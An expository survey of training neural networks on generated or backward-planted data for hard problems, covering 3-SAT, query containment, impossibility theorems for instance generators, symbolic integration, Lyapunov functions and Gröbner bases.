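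Classical algorithms still do better than neural networks. Skenderi and colleagues trained networks on 168,000 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 256 variables. NeuroSAT performed very poorly when trained with labels and much better when trained without them, solving 84.5% of the satisfiable test formulas. The best local search solved 99.98%. On 4-SAT, whose clauses have four literals, the scores were 47.5% for NeuroSAT trained without labels and 95.2% for local search.

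Achlioptas, Daswaney and Papakonstantinou generated data without a solver. They drew random formulas at density 5 or above and labeled them unsatisfiable, since the chance that even one in a million has a solution is negligible. For satisfiable formulas of the same density, they planted an assignment with the q^t rule. With 2,000 formulas of each kind and 10,000 variables per formula, NeuroSAT and a later network did no better than guessing, even after retraining on these formulas.

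The researchers then tried a small decision tree. Its inputs were statistics from the first 20,000 steps of WalkSAT on each formula, such as the number of unsatisfied clauses. They trained it on 80% of the formulas and tested it on the rest, averaging over 100 random splits:

| q | Density 5 | Density 7 | Density 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 98.99% | 99.00% | 98.91% |
| 0.4 | 99.02% | 99.03% | 99.00% |
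| 0.5 | 98.96% | 99.01% | 98.98% |
| 0.618 | 49.90% | 49.07% | 50.04% |

The tree fails exactly where the planting is balanced. For smaller q, the misleading pull leaves WalkSAT with more unsatisfied clauses than it has on a random formula, and the tree detects this difference. Its 99% accuracy therefore reflects how visible the planting is rather than a general ability to recognize satisfiability. The method still has some value on natural formulas, reaching 86% to 89% on solver-labelled formulas with 500 to 600 variables near the threshold, compared with 84% for the earlier network.

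Gal and colleagues instead fit planted formulas to a benchmark, G4SATBench. Their generator draws a random assignment, then builds clauses so that the number of literals it makes true in each clause follows the benchmark's distribution. It also matches the benchmark's clause lengths and variable frequencies. To make an unsatisfiable formula, it includes all eight possible clauses on the same three variables, which no assignment can satisfy together, and adds filler. At 250 variables, it produces a pair of formulas in 9 milliseconds, 438 times as fast as the solver. The paper's larger speed-ups, a millionfold at 500 variables and 10^14-fold at 1,000, rely on extrapolated solver times.

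After training on 10,000 of these formulas, a neural network correctly classified 64.0% of the benchmark's easy formulas, half of which are satisfiable. When trained on ordinary planted data, it stayed close to 50% regardless of the amount. The test set contained only 200 formulas, so the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. The formulas had at most 40 variables, a size at which the solver produces labelled data almost as fast as the generator. The experiment supports matching training formulas to the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the large speed-ups lead to better models.

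Gal and colleagues also added 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own training data. The share of clauses satisfied by the network's proposed assignments rose from 94.3% to 95.1% on easy formulas and from 94.2% to 95.1% on medium ones. A random assignment satisfies 87.5%.

This generator fits the bias to a benchmark, but the planting can still be detected. Suppose literals in the benchmark agree with a known solution 55% of the time. Copying that rate gives each variable an expected surplus of 1.26 at density 4.2, so the sum of the squared surpluses reveals the planting in large formulas. The generated unsatisfiable formulas are even easier to spot, because they contain all eight clauses on the same three variables, which a random formula of realistic size almost never does. A network could label all the generated data correctly by checking for those clauses and learn nothing useful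 about the benchmark. Gal and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting. A theorem about NP-hard decision problems also limits what any efficient generator of labelled instances can achieve.

### One label among many solutions

Multiple solutions also cause problems when a network must output an assignment. The formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) has two solutions, one with only a true and one with only b true. If both appear equally often as labels, a network that predicts each variable separately learns a probability of 50% for each. Rounding both up or both down then violates a clause. More generally, a planted label is a random choice among the formula's N(x) solutions, so even a perfect solver would match it only once in N(x) attempts on average.

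Solvers can make the labels inconsistent too. Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Learning Hard Optimization Problems*, studied job-shop scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of tasks on shared machines as early as possible. They created 5,000 versions of each problem by slowing down one machine by different amounts, then gave a commercial solver up to 30 minutes for each version. Nearly identical versions often received very different schedules. As an alternative, they went through the versions in order and chose each schedule to be as close as possible to the previous one without lengthening the schedule.

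They trained networks on both sets of labels and measured how much worse the resulting solutions were than the target solutions, after repairing any violated constraints. They ran a similar comparison on power grids, where the network chooses the output of each generator:

| Problem | Independent labels | Consistent labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling, 20 jobs on 20 machines (ta25) | 10.3% | 4.0% |
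| Scheduling, 50 jobs on 10 machines (swv11) | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| Power grid, 118 nodes | 3.80% | 0.36% |
| Power grid, 300 nodes | 22.9% | 0.12% |

The consistent scheduling labels also took 13.2 hours of computing time instead of 280, because each solution gave the solver a good starting point for the next. The power-grid results may overstate the usual benefit because Kotary and colleagues duplicated some generators, which added interchangeable solutions.

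This remedy is hard to apply to planted formulas because it requires a solver and assumes that similar instances have similar solutions. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan prove that, for long clauses and densities well below the threshold, nearly every variable in a typical solution is rigid, meaning that any solution that changes it also changes a constant fraction of all the variables. One extra clause can therefore force a very different label. Training to minimize the number of violated clauses avoids this problem because every satisfying assignment gets the same perfect score.

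## Database query containment, and a theorem about NP-hard problems

The unsatisfiable formulas from Gal and colleagues' generator were easy to recognize because each contained the same kind of small contradiction. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) argue that every efficient generator of labelled instances of an NP-hard problem has a related limitation. They prove a theorem about such generators and report an experiment on conjunctive query containment, a problem from database research.

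A conjunctive query retrieves everything in a database that meets a list of conditions. For example, a table might list who follows whom on a social network. Query p returns every person x who follows some y who follows x back. Query q returns every x who follows some z. Whatever the table holds, every answer to p is also an answer to q, so p is contained in q. But q is not contained in p, because if the table's only row has Ann following Bob, then Ann is an answer to q but not to p. Database software can use containment to find conditions it can drop without changing a query's result.

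In 1977 Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved that p is contained in q exactly when one can replace the variables of q with variables of p so that x stays x and every condition of q becomes a condition of p. In the example, replacing z with y works. Such a replacement is a short certificate that p is contained in q, so containment is in NP.

Containment is also NP-hard, because it can express graph colouring. Let p test whether there are three people who all follow one another. Let q have one variable for each point of a graph and, for each link, a condition that the person at one end follows the person at the other. A valid replacement assigns one of the three people to each point, and linked points must get different people because nobody in p follows themselves. So p is contained in q exactly when the graph can be coloured with three colours. Showing that it can't requires ruling out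 every replacement, and nobody knows a short certificate for that in general.

### A network trained on rewritten queries

Yehuda and colleagues labelled a seed set of query pairs with Vampire, an automated theorem prover. They then made 99 more pairs from each seed by rewriting the queries in ways that can't change the label. If p is contained in q, it stays contained when p becomes stricter or q becomes looser. If it isn't, the opposite changes are safe. Their supplement lists these rewrites:

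| Rewrite | Effect on the query | When p is contained in q | When it is not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge two variables | Stricter | Applied to p | Applied to q |
| Split a variable in two | Looser | Applied to q | Applied to p |
| Add a condition | Stricter | Applied to p | Applied to q |
| Delete a condition | Looser | Applied to q | Not used |
| Reorder the conditions | None | Applied to either | Applied to either |

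The rewrites are correct, but they make query length depend on the label. They lengthen p and shorten q only in contained pairs, and they lengthen q only in non-contained pairs. A network could therefore improve its score by comparing the lengths of the two queries, without learning anything about containment.

The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. It trained on 15 million samples. At 100 samples per seed, these came from only about 150,000 pairs that the prover had labelled. Yehuda and colleagues measured 94.2% accuracy on a test set made the same way.

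They also tested the network on two sets made without the rewrites. One consisted of all 537,477,120 pairs of small queries, and the other was a balanced set of large queries. Accuracy fell on both. Even a high score on the small pairs would be weak evidence that the network recognizes containment, because fewer than one pair in ten is contained and a program that always answers "no" scores above 90%.

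The same program scores only about 50% on the balanced set, so that set is the better test. To build it, the researchers drew conditions at random and adjusted the number of variables. They found experimentally that about half of the pairs are contained when q has 2/15 as many conditions per variable as p, provided p has at least as many conditions as q. For example, p might have 15 conditions on 5 variables and q might have 10 conditions on 25. The same process generates the contained and non-contained pairs, so the form of the queries is unlikely to reveal the answer.

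The experiment shows that a test set from the same generator as the training data can badly overstate a model's accuracy. A similar criticism applies to networks trained on integrals that a program made by working backwards. But the drop on small queries came from bias in the researchers' choice of rewrites, not from NP-hardness. Those pairs are small enough to label one by one, so the researchers could have trained on a uniform sample of them.

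### Random bits as certificates

The theorem concerns generators that never output a wrong label. Such a generator turns a string r of random bits into an instance x and a label, "yes" or "no", in time polynomial in the length of x.

1. Suppose the generator can output x. Then some string r makes it do so, and r is short because the generator has no time to read a long one.
2. Anyone who has x and r can rerun the generator on r, confirm that x comes out, and read the label.
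3. The label is always correct, so r is a certificate for "yes" if the label is "yes" and for "no" if the label is "no".

On the instances that the generator can output, both yes and no answers therefore have short certificates, which is the defining property of problems in both NP and coNP. In the query experiment, r would name a seed and list the rewrites applied to it. Anyone who trusted the seed's label could follow the list to confirm the new label.

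Now suppose the generator is complete, so that it can output every instance of an NP-hard problem. The random bits that generate a "no" instance then serve as a short certificate for it. Because the problem is NP-hard, an efficient translation turns each logical formula into an instance of the problem, and unsatisfiable formulas become "no" instances. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short certificate, the random bits that generate its translation, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, no efficient generator is complete for an NP-hard decision problem.

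Versions of this result are older than its use in machine learning. Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999) wanted to test algorithms on problems with known answers. In *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, they proved that a generator for an NP-complete problem would imply NP = coNP if it were always correct and produced every instance with roughly its natural frequency.

They also considered generators that sometimes miss a solution. If such errors were rare for every solvable instance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger complexity classes above NP, and most theorists doubt that it collapses.

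Karg and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out Achlioptas, Daswaney and Papakonstantinou's shortcut of labelling every random formula at density 5 unsatisfiable, because the theorem specifies "for every solvable instance" and the shortcut is wrong every time a satisfiable formula comes up. The shortcut is efficient, representative and almost always right, but on its own it would produce worthless data, since every label is the same.

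### How much a generator has to miss

The theorem shows that some instances are missing but puts no useful bound on their number. There must be infinitely many, because a programmer could add a finite list by hand, but they could still be extremely rare. Of the 2^100 instances that are 100 bits long, a generator might miss 2^50, or about a quadrillion, and output all the others equally often. Its distance from the uniform distribution would be about 10^−15, which no practical test would detect. The theorem therefore doesn't support Yehuda and colleagues' broader conclusion that methods that need dense, uniform training data can't solve computationally hard problems.

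The same proof does give a condition that representative generators must meet. If an always-correct generator is within distance d of the target distribution, the instances it never outputs have a total target probability of at most d. Every other instance has a short certificate for its label, so a representative generator can exist only if nearly all target instances have such certificates. For random 3-SAT near the threshold, researchers know of no such certificates for typical unsatisfiable formulas. This is a stronger reason than the general NP-hardness of satisfiability to doubt that anyone can generate representative labelled formulas there.

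Missing instances also limit which failures a generated test set can detect. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the target distribution and the domination factor is 100. The model then fails on each generated test instance with probability at least 1 in 10,000, so a test set of 100,000 would almost certainly include a failure. Karg and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee. But if the model fails only on instances that the generator never outputs, no test set from that generator, however large, will reveal those failures.

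### When generated data give the answer away

Yehuda and colleagues construct an extreme example, in which every efficient generator leaks the label in the first bit. They start with a set L1 of words that efficient programs almost never produce. To find such words, they define a program P that picks a program at random from the first few in a list of all randomized programs, runs it for slightly more than polynomial time, and outputs the result. The number of programs that P chooses from grows very slowly with the length of the word, so no efficient program can output a long word much more often than P does.

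A theorem from Dmitry Itsykson and colleagues then provides another program. At infinitely many lengths, almost all of its outputs are words that P almost never outputs. These words make up L1. Yehuda and colleagues put an extra bit in front of each word, and this bit is the correct answer unless the rest of the word is in L1. A model that reads only the first bit would score almost 100% on any efficiently generated test set, although it can't solve the full problem.

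The researchers state that L1 is NP-hard, but their published proof does not show this, and there is reason to doubt it. If L1 were NP-hard in the usual sense, an efficient translation would turn every satisfiable formula into a member of L1. A program could then build satisfiable formulas around chosen solutions and translate them to produce members of L1 on demand, which seems to contradict the rarity of those members. A weaker form of NP-hardness might survive this objection. The construction does support the more modest conclusion that a problem can have instances that every efficient generator almost always misses.

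A more natural example is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph contains a clique of size k, which is a set of k points that all link to one another. A program can make "yes" instances by planting a clique. It can make "no" instances by planting a colouring with k − 1 colours, because the points of a clique all need different colours. Recognizing graphs with such a clique is NP-complete, and so is recognizing graphs with such a colouring.

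Yet an efficient algorithm can tell the two groups apart, as *Disjoint NP-Pairs and Propositional Proof Systems* (Glaßer, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) explains. The algorithm relies on work by László Lovász and Éva Tardos. Lovász found an efficiently computable number that is at least k for every graph with the clique and at most k − 1 for every graph with the colouring. A network that learned to compute this number could classify all the generated graphs correctly but still fail on graphs that have neither a clique of size k nor a colouring with k − 1 colours. For those graphs, the correct answer is "no", but the number can be k or more.

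### Certificates both ways do not make a task easy

The generated task, which the abstract of the 2020 paper calls an "easier" sub-problem, can be easier than an NP-hard problem and still be very hard. For the question "Does n have a prime factor below k?", both yes and no answers have certificates, and Kalai's algorithm gives a complete and representative generator. A model that answered this question correctly for every k could be used to find a factor of n by binary search.

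The example carries over to NP-hard problems. A program can choose two primes, multiply them to get n, pick a k, and write "n has a factor between 1 and k" as a logical formula that encodes the steps of multiplication. It can then use the primes to label the formula correctly as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. If factoring is hard, no efficient solver can solve all such formulas without being given the primes. These formulas are far from representative of random 3-SAT.

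Calling the generated task "not NP-hard" also raises a technical problem. A solver only has to be right on instances that the generator can output, and may answer anything on the rest. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) calls this a promise problem, and counts it as NP-hard only if every correct solver, however it answers on the other instances, would be powerful enough to solve all of NP. Whether a generated task can be NP-hard in this sense depends on how one is allowed to use the solver.

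A many-one reduction translates each formula into a single instance and adopts the solver's answer. Under these reductions, the generated task can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. A solver that answers "no" on exactly the instances that the generator can label "no", and "yes" on all others, is right on every generated instance. If the task were NP-hard, some reduction would translate every unsatisfiable formula into an instance on which this solver answers "no". The generator's random bits certify that answer, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate too. Glaßer and colleagues give a short proof of this kind.

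A Turing reduction may query the solver many times and choose each query based on earlier answers. Even and colleagues found a promise problem that is NP-hard under these reductions and has certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. Each instance is a pair of formulas, with the promise that exactly one is satisfiable, and the question is whether it is the first. A satisfying assignment for either formula certifies the answer.

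This solver can be used to find a solution to an ordinary formula one variable at a time, much as a decision procedure can. At each step, the search gives the solver two copies of the formula, one with the next variable set to false and one with it set to true, and keeps the copy the solver picks. If exactly one copy is satisfiable, the promise holds and the solver picks correctly. If both are satisfiable, either choice works. If neither is, the choice doesn't matter, because the final assignment will fail a direct check.

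This example doesn't show that a generated task can be NP-hard. A generated task's promise is always in NP, because the generator's random bits certify that an instance is among its outputs. Confirming Even and colleagues' promise, however, requires showing that one of the formulas is unsatisfiable. They conjectured that no promise problem with certificates for both yes and no answers is NP-hard if its promise is in NP. The conjecture would also imply that no public-key cryptosystem is NP-hard to break. Glaßer and colleagues still listed it as open in 2014. So the claim that generators sample only tasks that aren't NP-hard follows from NP ≠ coNP for many-one reductions, but remained a conjecture for Turing reductions.

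### Generating only "yes" instances

The impossibility proof depends on certifying "no" answers, but a training set for a search problem may not need any "no" labels. Planting can produce every satisfiable formula.

In *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems* (1990), Laura Sanchis asked whether every problem in NP has an efficient complete generator of "yes" instances. The question is still open. The stock-example generator doesn't settle it, because that generator needs a "yes" instance of each length to output when its random guess fails, and for some problems even one may be hard to find. Iwama wrote in *co-NP 集合の NP 集合による近似について*, a 1993 paper on generating test cases for satisfiability, that most problems in NP appear to have efficient complete generators. Proving that all of them do, or finding one that doesn't, would resolve major open questions in complexity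 theory.

Generation may also become harder when the user wants a particular kind of instance. Sanchis (1993), in *Constructing Language Instances Based on Partial Information*, studied programs that receive the beginning of an instance and have to complete it to a "yes" instance. If the prescribed part is long enough, some problems in NP have no efficient method for doing this unless P = NP. In the extreme case, the user prescribes the whole instance, and the program has to solve the original problem of deciding whether it is a "yes". Better results are possible for particular problems. *Generating hard and diverse test sets for NP-hard graph problems* (1995) presents efficient generators for several graph problems, designed to produce test sets that are both hard and diverse.

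Planting a proof instead of a solution can also generate a large share of the "no" instances. Iwama starts with a contradiction, such as the two clauses (a) and (not a), and applies rules of logic backwards. The clause (a) can become (a or b) and (a or not b), and (not a) can become (not a or b) and (not a or not b). The contradiction is less obvious in the four new clauses, but no assignment satisfies them all.

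When run forwards, the proof sometimes has to copy a clause to use it more than once. If the number of copies is at most a fixed polynomial in the number of clauses, a program can generate all the resulting formulas in polynomial time. A larger polynomial gives a larger set, but no polynomial covers every unsatisfiable formula unless NP = coNP. Recognizing the formulas in any one of these sets is NP-complete, so there is no simple test for membership if P ≠ NP. A network might still distinguish these formulas from the satisfiable ones in its training data, as with cliques and colourings.

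### The claim that human-like intelligence is unlearnable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made the much stronger claim that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable, even under idealized conditions. In their scenario, an engineer can sample as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as the available time allows. The difficulty is therefore in learning from the pairs, whereas in Yehuda and colleagues' theorem it is in obtaining them.

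In the task, called AI-by-Learning, a learner has access to a distribution of situation-behaviour pairs and must find a program within a given length limit. The program has to choose an acceptable behaviour more often than random guessing would, by a margin of at least one over some polynomial in the size of the situation, which is a very low standard.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. Each instance is a distribution of bit strings with one-bit labels, with the guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin flip. With an efficient learner that worked on every distribution, one could decide which case holds by running the learner and testing whether the resulting program beats chance on fresh samples. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable,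 no such learner exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof changes distributions partway through. The claim concerns pairs produced by people, but the proof requires a learner that works on any distribution an efficient program can sample. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess. A learner could exploit that structure and still fail on the distributions used in the proof.

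With "image labels" in place of "human behaviour", the same proof would show that networks can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that they learned to classify years ago. It would even show that they can't learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula may have only two literals per clause and be easy to solve.

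One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones whose outputs no efficient learner can predict. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations on paper, and that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data also contain code for the algorithm, a learner might not have to infer it from inputs and outputs. Removing the steps and the code from the data would make the task hard, but the task would no longer be learning from human data in general.

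The objection shows that the proof fails, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like intelligence is learnable. A valid proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that its actual distribution is hard to learn. The argument about training on factored RSA numbers meets this standard because it specifies the distribution and assumes that factoring is hard on exactly those numbers.

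## Integrals and Lyapunov functions, made by working backwards

Differentiating a function only requires following fixed rules, but integrating one, the reverse operation, often takes guesswork. A program can therefore make a solved integration problem by choosing the answer and differentiating it. Researchers in this field call this kind of planting backward generation. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) used it to train a transformer on tens of millions of integrals.

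Integration is not a total search problem, because some functions, such as e^(x²), have no integral that can be written with the usual functions. The verifier differentiates a proposed answer and tests whether the result equals the original function, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether two such expressions are equal, as Davis (2019) points out in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*. In practice, algebra software can usually decide this.

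### Three generators

Lample and Charton built random expressions from up to 15 operations, the variable x and small integers. They turned these into solved examples in three ways:

1. The forward generator draws a random function and asks SymPy, a free algebra program, to integrate it. For x(x + 4)/(x + 2), the answer is x²/2 + 2x − 4 log(x + 2). The generator discards any function that SymPy can't integrate.
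2. The backward generator draws a random function and differentiates it. Starting from x · tan²(x), it gets the problem tan²(x) + 2x · tan(x)/cos²(x).
3. The last generator uses integration by parts, ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG, where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. It draws F and G at random, and if it already knows the integral of fG, it gets the integral of Fg for free. For F = x + √2 and G = tan(x), the product fG is tan(x), whose integral is −log(cos(x)). The integral of (x + √2)/cos²(x) is therefore (x + √2) · tan(x) + log(cos(x)).

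The resulting datasets look very different:

| Generator | Solved examples | Average problem length, in symbols | Average answer length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 |

With random formulas, planting favours instances with many solutions. That isn't the trouble here, since a function has only one integral apart from an added constant. The bias comes from drawing short answers, because differentiation usually makes an expression longer. Simple problems with long answers hardly ever appear. For example, the integral of x³ sin(x) is

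−x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x),

which takes 15 operations to write. There are about 10^34 expressions of up to that size, so 40 million random draws will almost certainly miss this one.

### Testing on another generator's problems

Lample and Charton's network proposes up to 50 answers to each problem, and they counted the problem as solved if any of the 50 passed the verifier. They trained four networks and tested each on new problems from all three generators:

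| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Every network solved nearly all the problems from its own generator, but the forward and backward networks failed on most of each other's. Lample and Charton attribute this to length. A network trained only on backward data learns that integrating makes expressions shorter, which doesn't hold for forward problems. The by-parts column fits this, since those problems are about as long as the forward ones and the forward network solved most of them. But the datasets differ in more than length. The forward data contain only problems that SymPy can solve, and SymPy solves 30% of the backward test set.

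The forward network solved some problems that SymPy could not, such as x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x · tan(x) + 1, whose integral is x² · tan(x) + x. So a network can go somewhat beyond the solver that labelled its data.

Lample and Charton attribute the low scores to how the data were made rather than to a failure to generalize, and they think mixing generators fixes the problem. The third row is the best evidence for this, because integration by parts needs no outside solver and still doubled the score on forward problems. However, the network in that row still missed 44% of them. The 94.3% in the last row is less informative, because that network had trained on forward data.

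The scores near 100% may also be somewhat inflated. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) questions whether splitting such a dataset at random gives an independent test, because many examples are so similar.

### What Davis found missing

Lample and Charton also compared their network with commercial algebra software on 500 backward problems. The network solved 98.4% with its first answer, while Mathematica solved 84.0%, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%.

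Davis called this an impressive accomplishment but objected to the claim that the network outperforms such software. The test consisted of very long expressions that happen to have much shorter integrals, a category that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to care about. He also listed kinds of problem that the generators leave out:

- Some problems become easy once simplified. The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) equals 1, so its integral is x. The backward generator simplifies its problems before storing them and can't produce this one, and the forward generator would have to stumble on it by chance.
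- A sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward problem is in none of the datasets.
- No problem contains a second letter, so the network can't handle 1/(x² + a²), which a high-school calculus student can.
- Most complicated functions have no elementary integral. Mathematica gives up on these, but the network always returns an answer, which is then always wrong unless someone checks it.

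Davis suspected that the network might also rely on the fixed order in which a differentiation program writes out its terms, but he had not tested this. Roger Germundsson, who headed research at the company that makes Mathematica, similarly complained in Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks* that the training data was "a thin slice of possible expressions". Lample and Charton's group replied that simple changes would let the method cover more kinds of function.

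That is probably true of most items on the list. Davis himself suggested a program that turns simple expressions into complicated equivalents, which would supply the missing simplification problems. But someone has to notice each gap before fixing it.

### Failures next to solved problems

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, looked for gaps by making small changes to problems that the network could solve. They used the version trained on all three generators:

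| Problem | First answer wrong | All 10 answers wrong | All 50 answers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a · x^42 | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| a · cos(bx) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| A solved problem times a constant | 16.3% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Sum of two solved problems | 15.0% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| Sum of four solved problems | 79.2% | 69.0% | 52.5% |

The network correctly integrated 26x^42, for instance, but its answer for 88x^42 was 8x^43 instead of (88/43)x^43. The constants were between 1 and 100, as were 99.4% of the positive integers in a large sample of the training data. Welleck and colleagues built the sums from short problems to keep their total lengths within the range seen in training. Unusual sizes therefore don't explain these failures, though they did raise the error rate. The first answer was wrong for 1.6% of problems with up to 15 operations and for 59.2% of problems with 35.

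Searching more of the network's possible answers wouldn't have helped much, because in 91.6% of the forward problems where its first answer was wrong, the network scored that answer above the reference solution. The mixture of generators may have been only part of the problem. Welleck and colleagues suspect that even a huge dataset contains too few examples of any one type, such as a · cos(bx), to force the network to learn the rule rather than something that merely fits the examples.

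Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, responded to the criticism of brittleness with experiments on matrices. He trained networks to compute the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, which are numbers that describe how it stretches space. Random matrices drawn in the usual way have eigenvalues that follow a semicircular distribution. A network trained on 5 × 5 matrices of this kind scored 100% on new ones, but at most 39% on matrices with six other eigenvalue distributions. A network trained on matrices whose eigenvalues followed the Laplace distribution, which includes more extreme values, scored 100% on all seven distributions.

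The Laplace network even learned the semicircular matrices faster, reaching 99% accuracy on them after 2.7 million examples instead of 3.6 million. So examples from a representative generator are not always the best ones to train on. But Charton could choose any distribution of problems, because an ordinary program can compute eigenvalues. Someone who works backwards can choose only the distribution of answers, and those answers determine which problems the network trains on.

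### Building a system around a Lyapunov function

Backward generation matters more when no solver exists. A dynamical system is a rule that gives the speed and direction of movement at every point, such as the equations for planetary orbits. It is stable around a resting point if every path that starts close enough to that point stays close. In 1892 Lyapunov proved that a system is stable if it has a function V, now called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the resting point, is positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases along any path. V is like height in a bowl, where a marble that never rolls uphill can't escape.

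If f(x) is the movement at point x, the last condition says that

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0,

where ∇V, the gradient, points in the direction in which V rises fastest. Nobody knows a general method for finding V. Algorithms exist for small systems of polynomials, where they look for a V that is a sum of squares.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, start from V and build a system that it fits. The easiest choice is f = −∇V, which always moves straight downhill. But then a network could find V just by integrating f, which is a much easier task. They avoid this in two steps, shown here for V = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y):

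1. Multiply each part of −∇V by a random function that is never negative. Multiplying the first part by x² and the second by 1 gives (−2x³, −2y).
2. Add a random movement at right angles to the gradient, which leaves V unchanged. One such movement is 3x · (−y, x), or (−3xy, 3x²).

The system is then f = (−2x³ − 3xy, 3x² − 2y). In ∇V · f, the terms from the second step cancel, leaving −4x⁴ − 4y², which is never positive. V is therefore a Lyapunov function for this system, although this is no longer obvious from the equations.

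Any system with V as its Lyapunov function can be split into a part along the gradient of V and a part perpendicular to it, so the method can in principle generate a very wide range of systems. The hard part is keeping the equations from revealing V. A standard way of computing perpendicular directions would put the gradient's length into the equations, and a network could use it to recover V. Alfarano and colleagues chose other directions and simplified the resulting equations.

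### The effect of a few forward examples

They made a million polynomial systems this way, and a million others with functions such as sines and exponentials. For comparison, they ran a sum-of-squares solver on random polynomial systems and kept those it could solve. This produced 100,000 forward examples with Lyapunov functions and another 300,000 with barrier functions, which meet a weaker condition because they may be zero away from the resting point.

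A stable system can have infinitely many Lyapunov functions, so a network's answer can be correct without matching the label. Alfarano and colleagues therefore checked every answer with a verifier, again allowing 50 attempts per system. The network trained on backward polynomial systems solved more than 99% of new systems from the same generator. It also solved 73% of the forward systems with Lyapunov functions, whereas the backward-trained network for integrals solved only 27.5% of forward problems. A network trained on forward examples with Lyapunov functions solved only 10% of the backward systems.

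Adding a few forward examples to the million backward ones made a large difference:

| Forward examples added | Forward systems with Lyapunov functions | Forward systems with barrier functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 35% |
| 30 with barrier functions | 75% | 61% |
| 300 with barrier functions | 83% | 89% |
| 30,000 with barrier functions | 89% | 95% |
| 100 with Lyapunov functions | 82% | 29% |
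| 10,000 with Lyapunov functions | 86% | 38% |

Three hundred examples are only 0.03% of the training data, too few to teach a network this kind of mathematics from scratch. More likely, the network already had most of the skill and learned from the examples what sort of answer forward problems need. This makes a slow solver for easy cases much more useful, since it only has to label a few hundred problems.

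However, the forward test sets aren't representative of stable systems in general, because they contain only systems with two or three equations that the solver could handle. Alfarano and colleagues also acknowledge that no good benchmark exists for non-polynomial systems.

### Systems beyond the reach of existing methods

To test whether the networks could find anything new, the researchers drew random systems and removed those that a quick test showed to be unstable. The best network found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of the polynomial systems with two or three equations and 10.1% of those with up to five. Findlyap, the researchers' version of the standard sum-of-squares tool SOSTOOLS, found them for 1.1% and 0.7%. No general algorithm exists for non-polynomial systems, but a network found functions for about 2,500 of 19,746 (12.7%). The best earlier neural method found them for 3.5%, though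 it was designed for a somewhat different task.

Nobody knows how many of the remaining systems are stable, so a perfect solver might not score much higher. For non-polynomial systems, the strictest check covered only a limited region around the resting point, so it did not prove that V works everywhere.

Alfarano and colleagues also gave 75 of the forward problems to 25 first-year master's students, three each. The students had half an hour for their three problems and solved 9.3% of the 75. The network scored 84% on the set these problems came from. This shows that the problems are hard for students with limited time, but it is weak evidence of how experts would do.

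Adding 1,000 of the network's own verified solutions to its training data further raised its score on new random systems with up to five equations, from 9.6% to 11.9%. With 5,000, that score stayed the same, but accuracy on forward systems with Lyapunov functions fell from 84% to 72%.

### The approach in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use backward generation for Gröbner bases. A Gröbner basis is a system of polynomial equations rewritten in a form that is easier to solve, much as schoolbook elimination does for linear equations. Computing one can be extremely slow, but scrambling one is easy. Take the basis x − y = 0 and y² − 1 = 0, which has the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding x times the second equation to the first gives xy² − y = 0. Adding y times the result to y² − 1 = 0 gives xy³ − 1 = 0. The two new equations have the same solutions as the old ones, but you can no longer read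 the solutions off.

*HATSolver* (2025) trains transformers on pairs made this way, using a method that Hiroshi Kera and colleagues introduced. *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation* (Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon, 2025) proves that the method produces sufficiently general examples, and presents this as an answer to Lample and Charton's call for diverse or representative training problems. The proof guarantees variety, but it doesn't ensure that each kind of system appears as often in the training examples as in the problems people want to solve.

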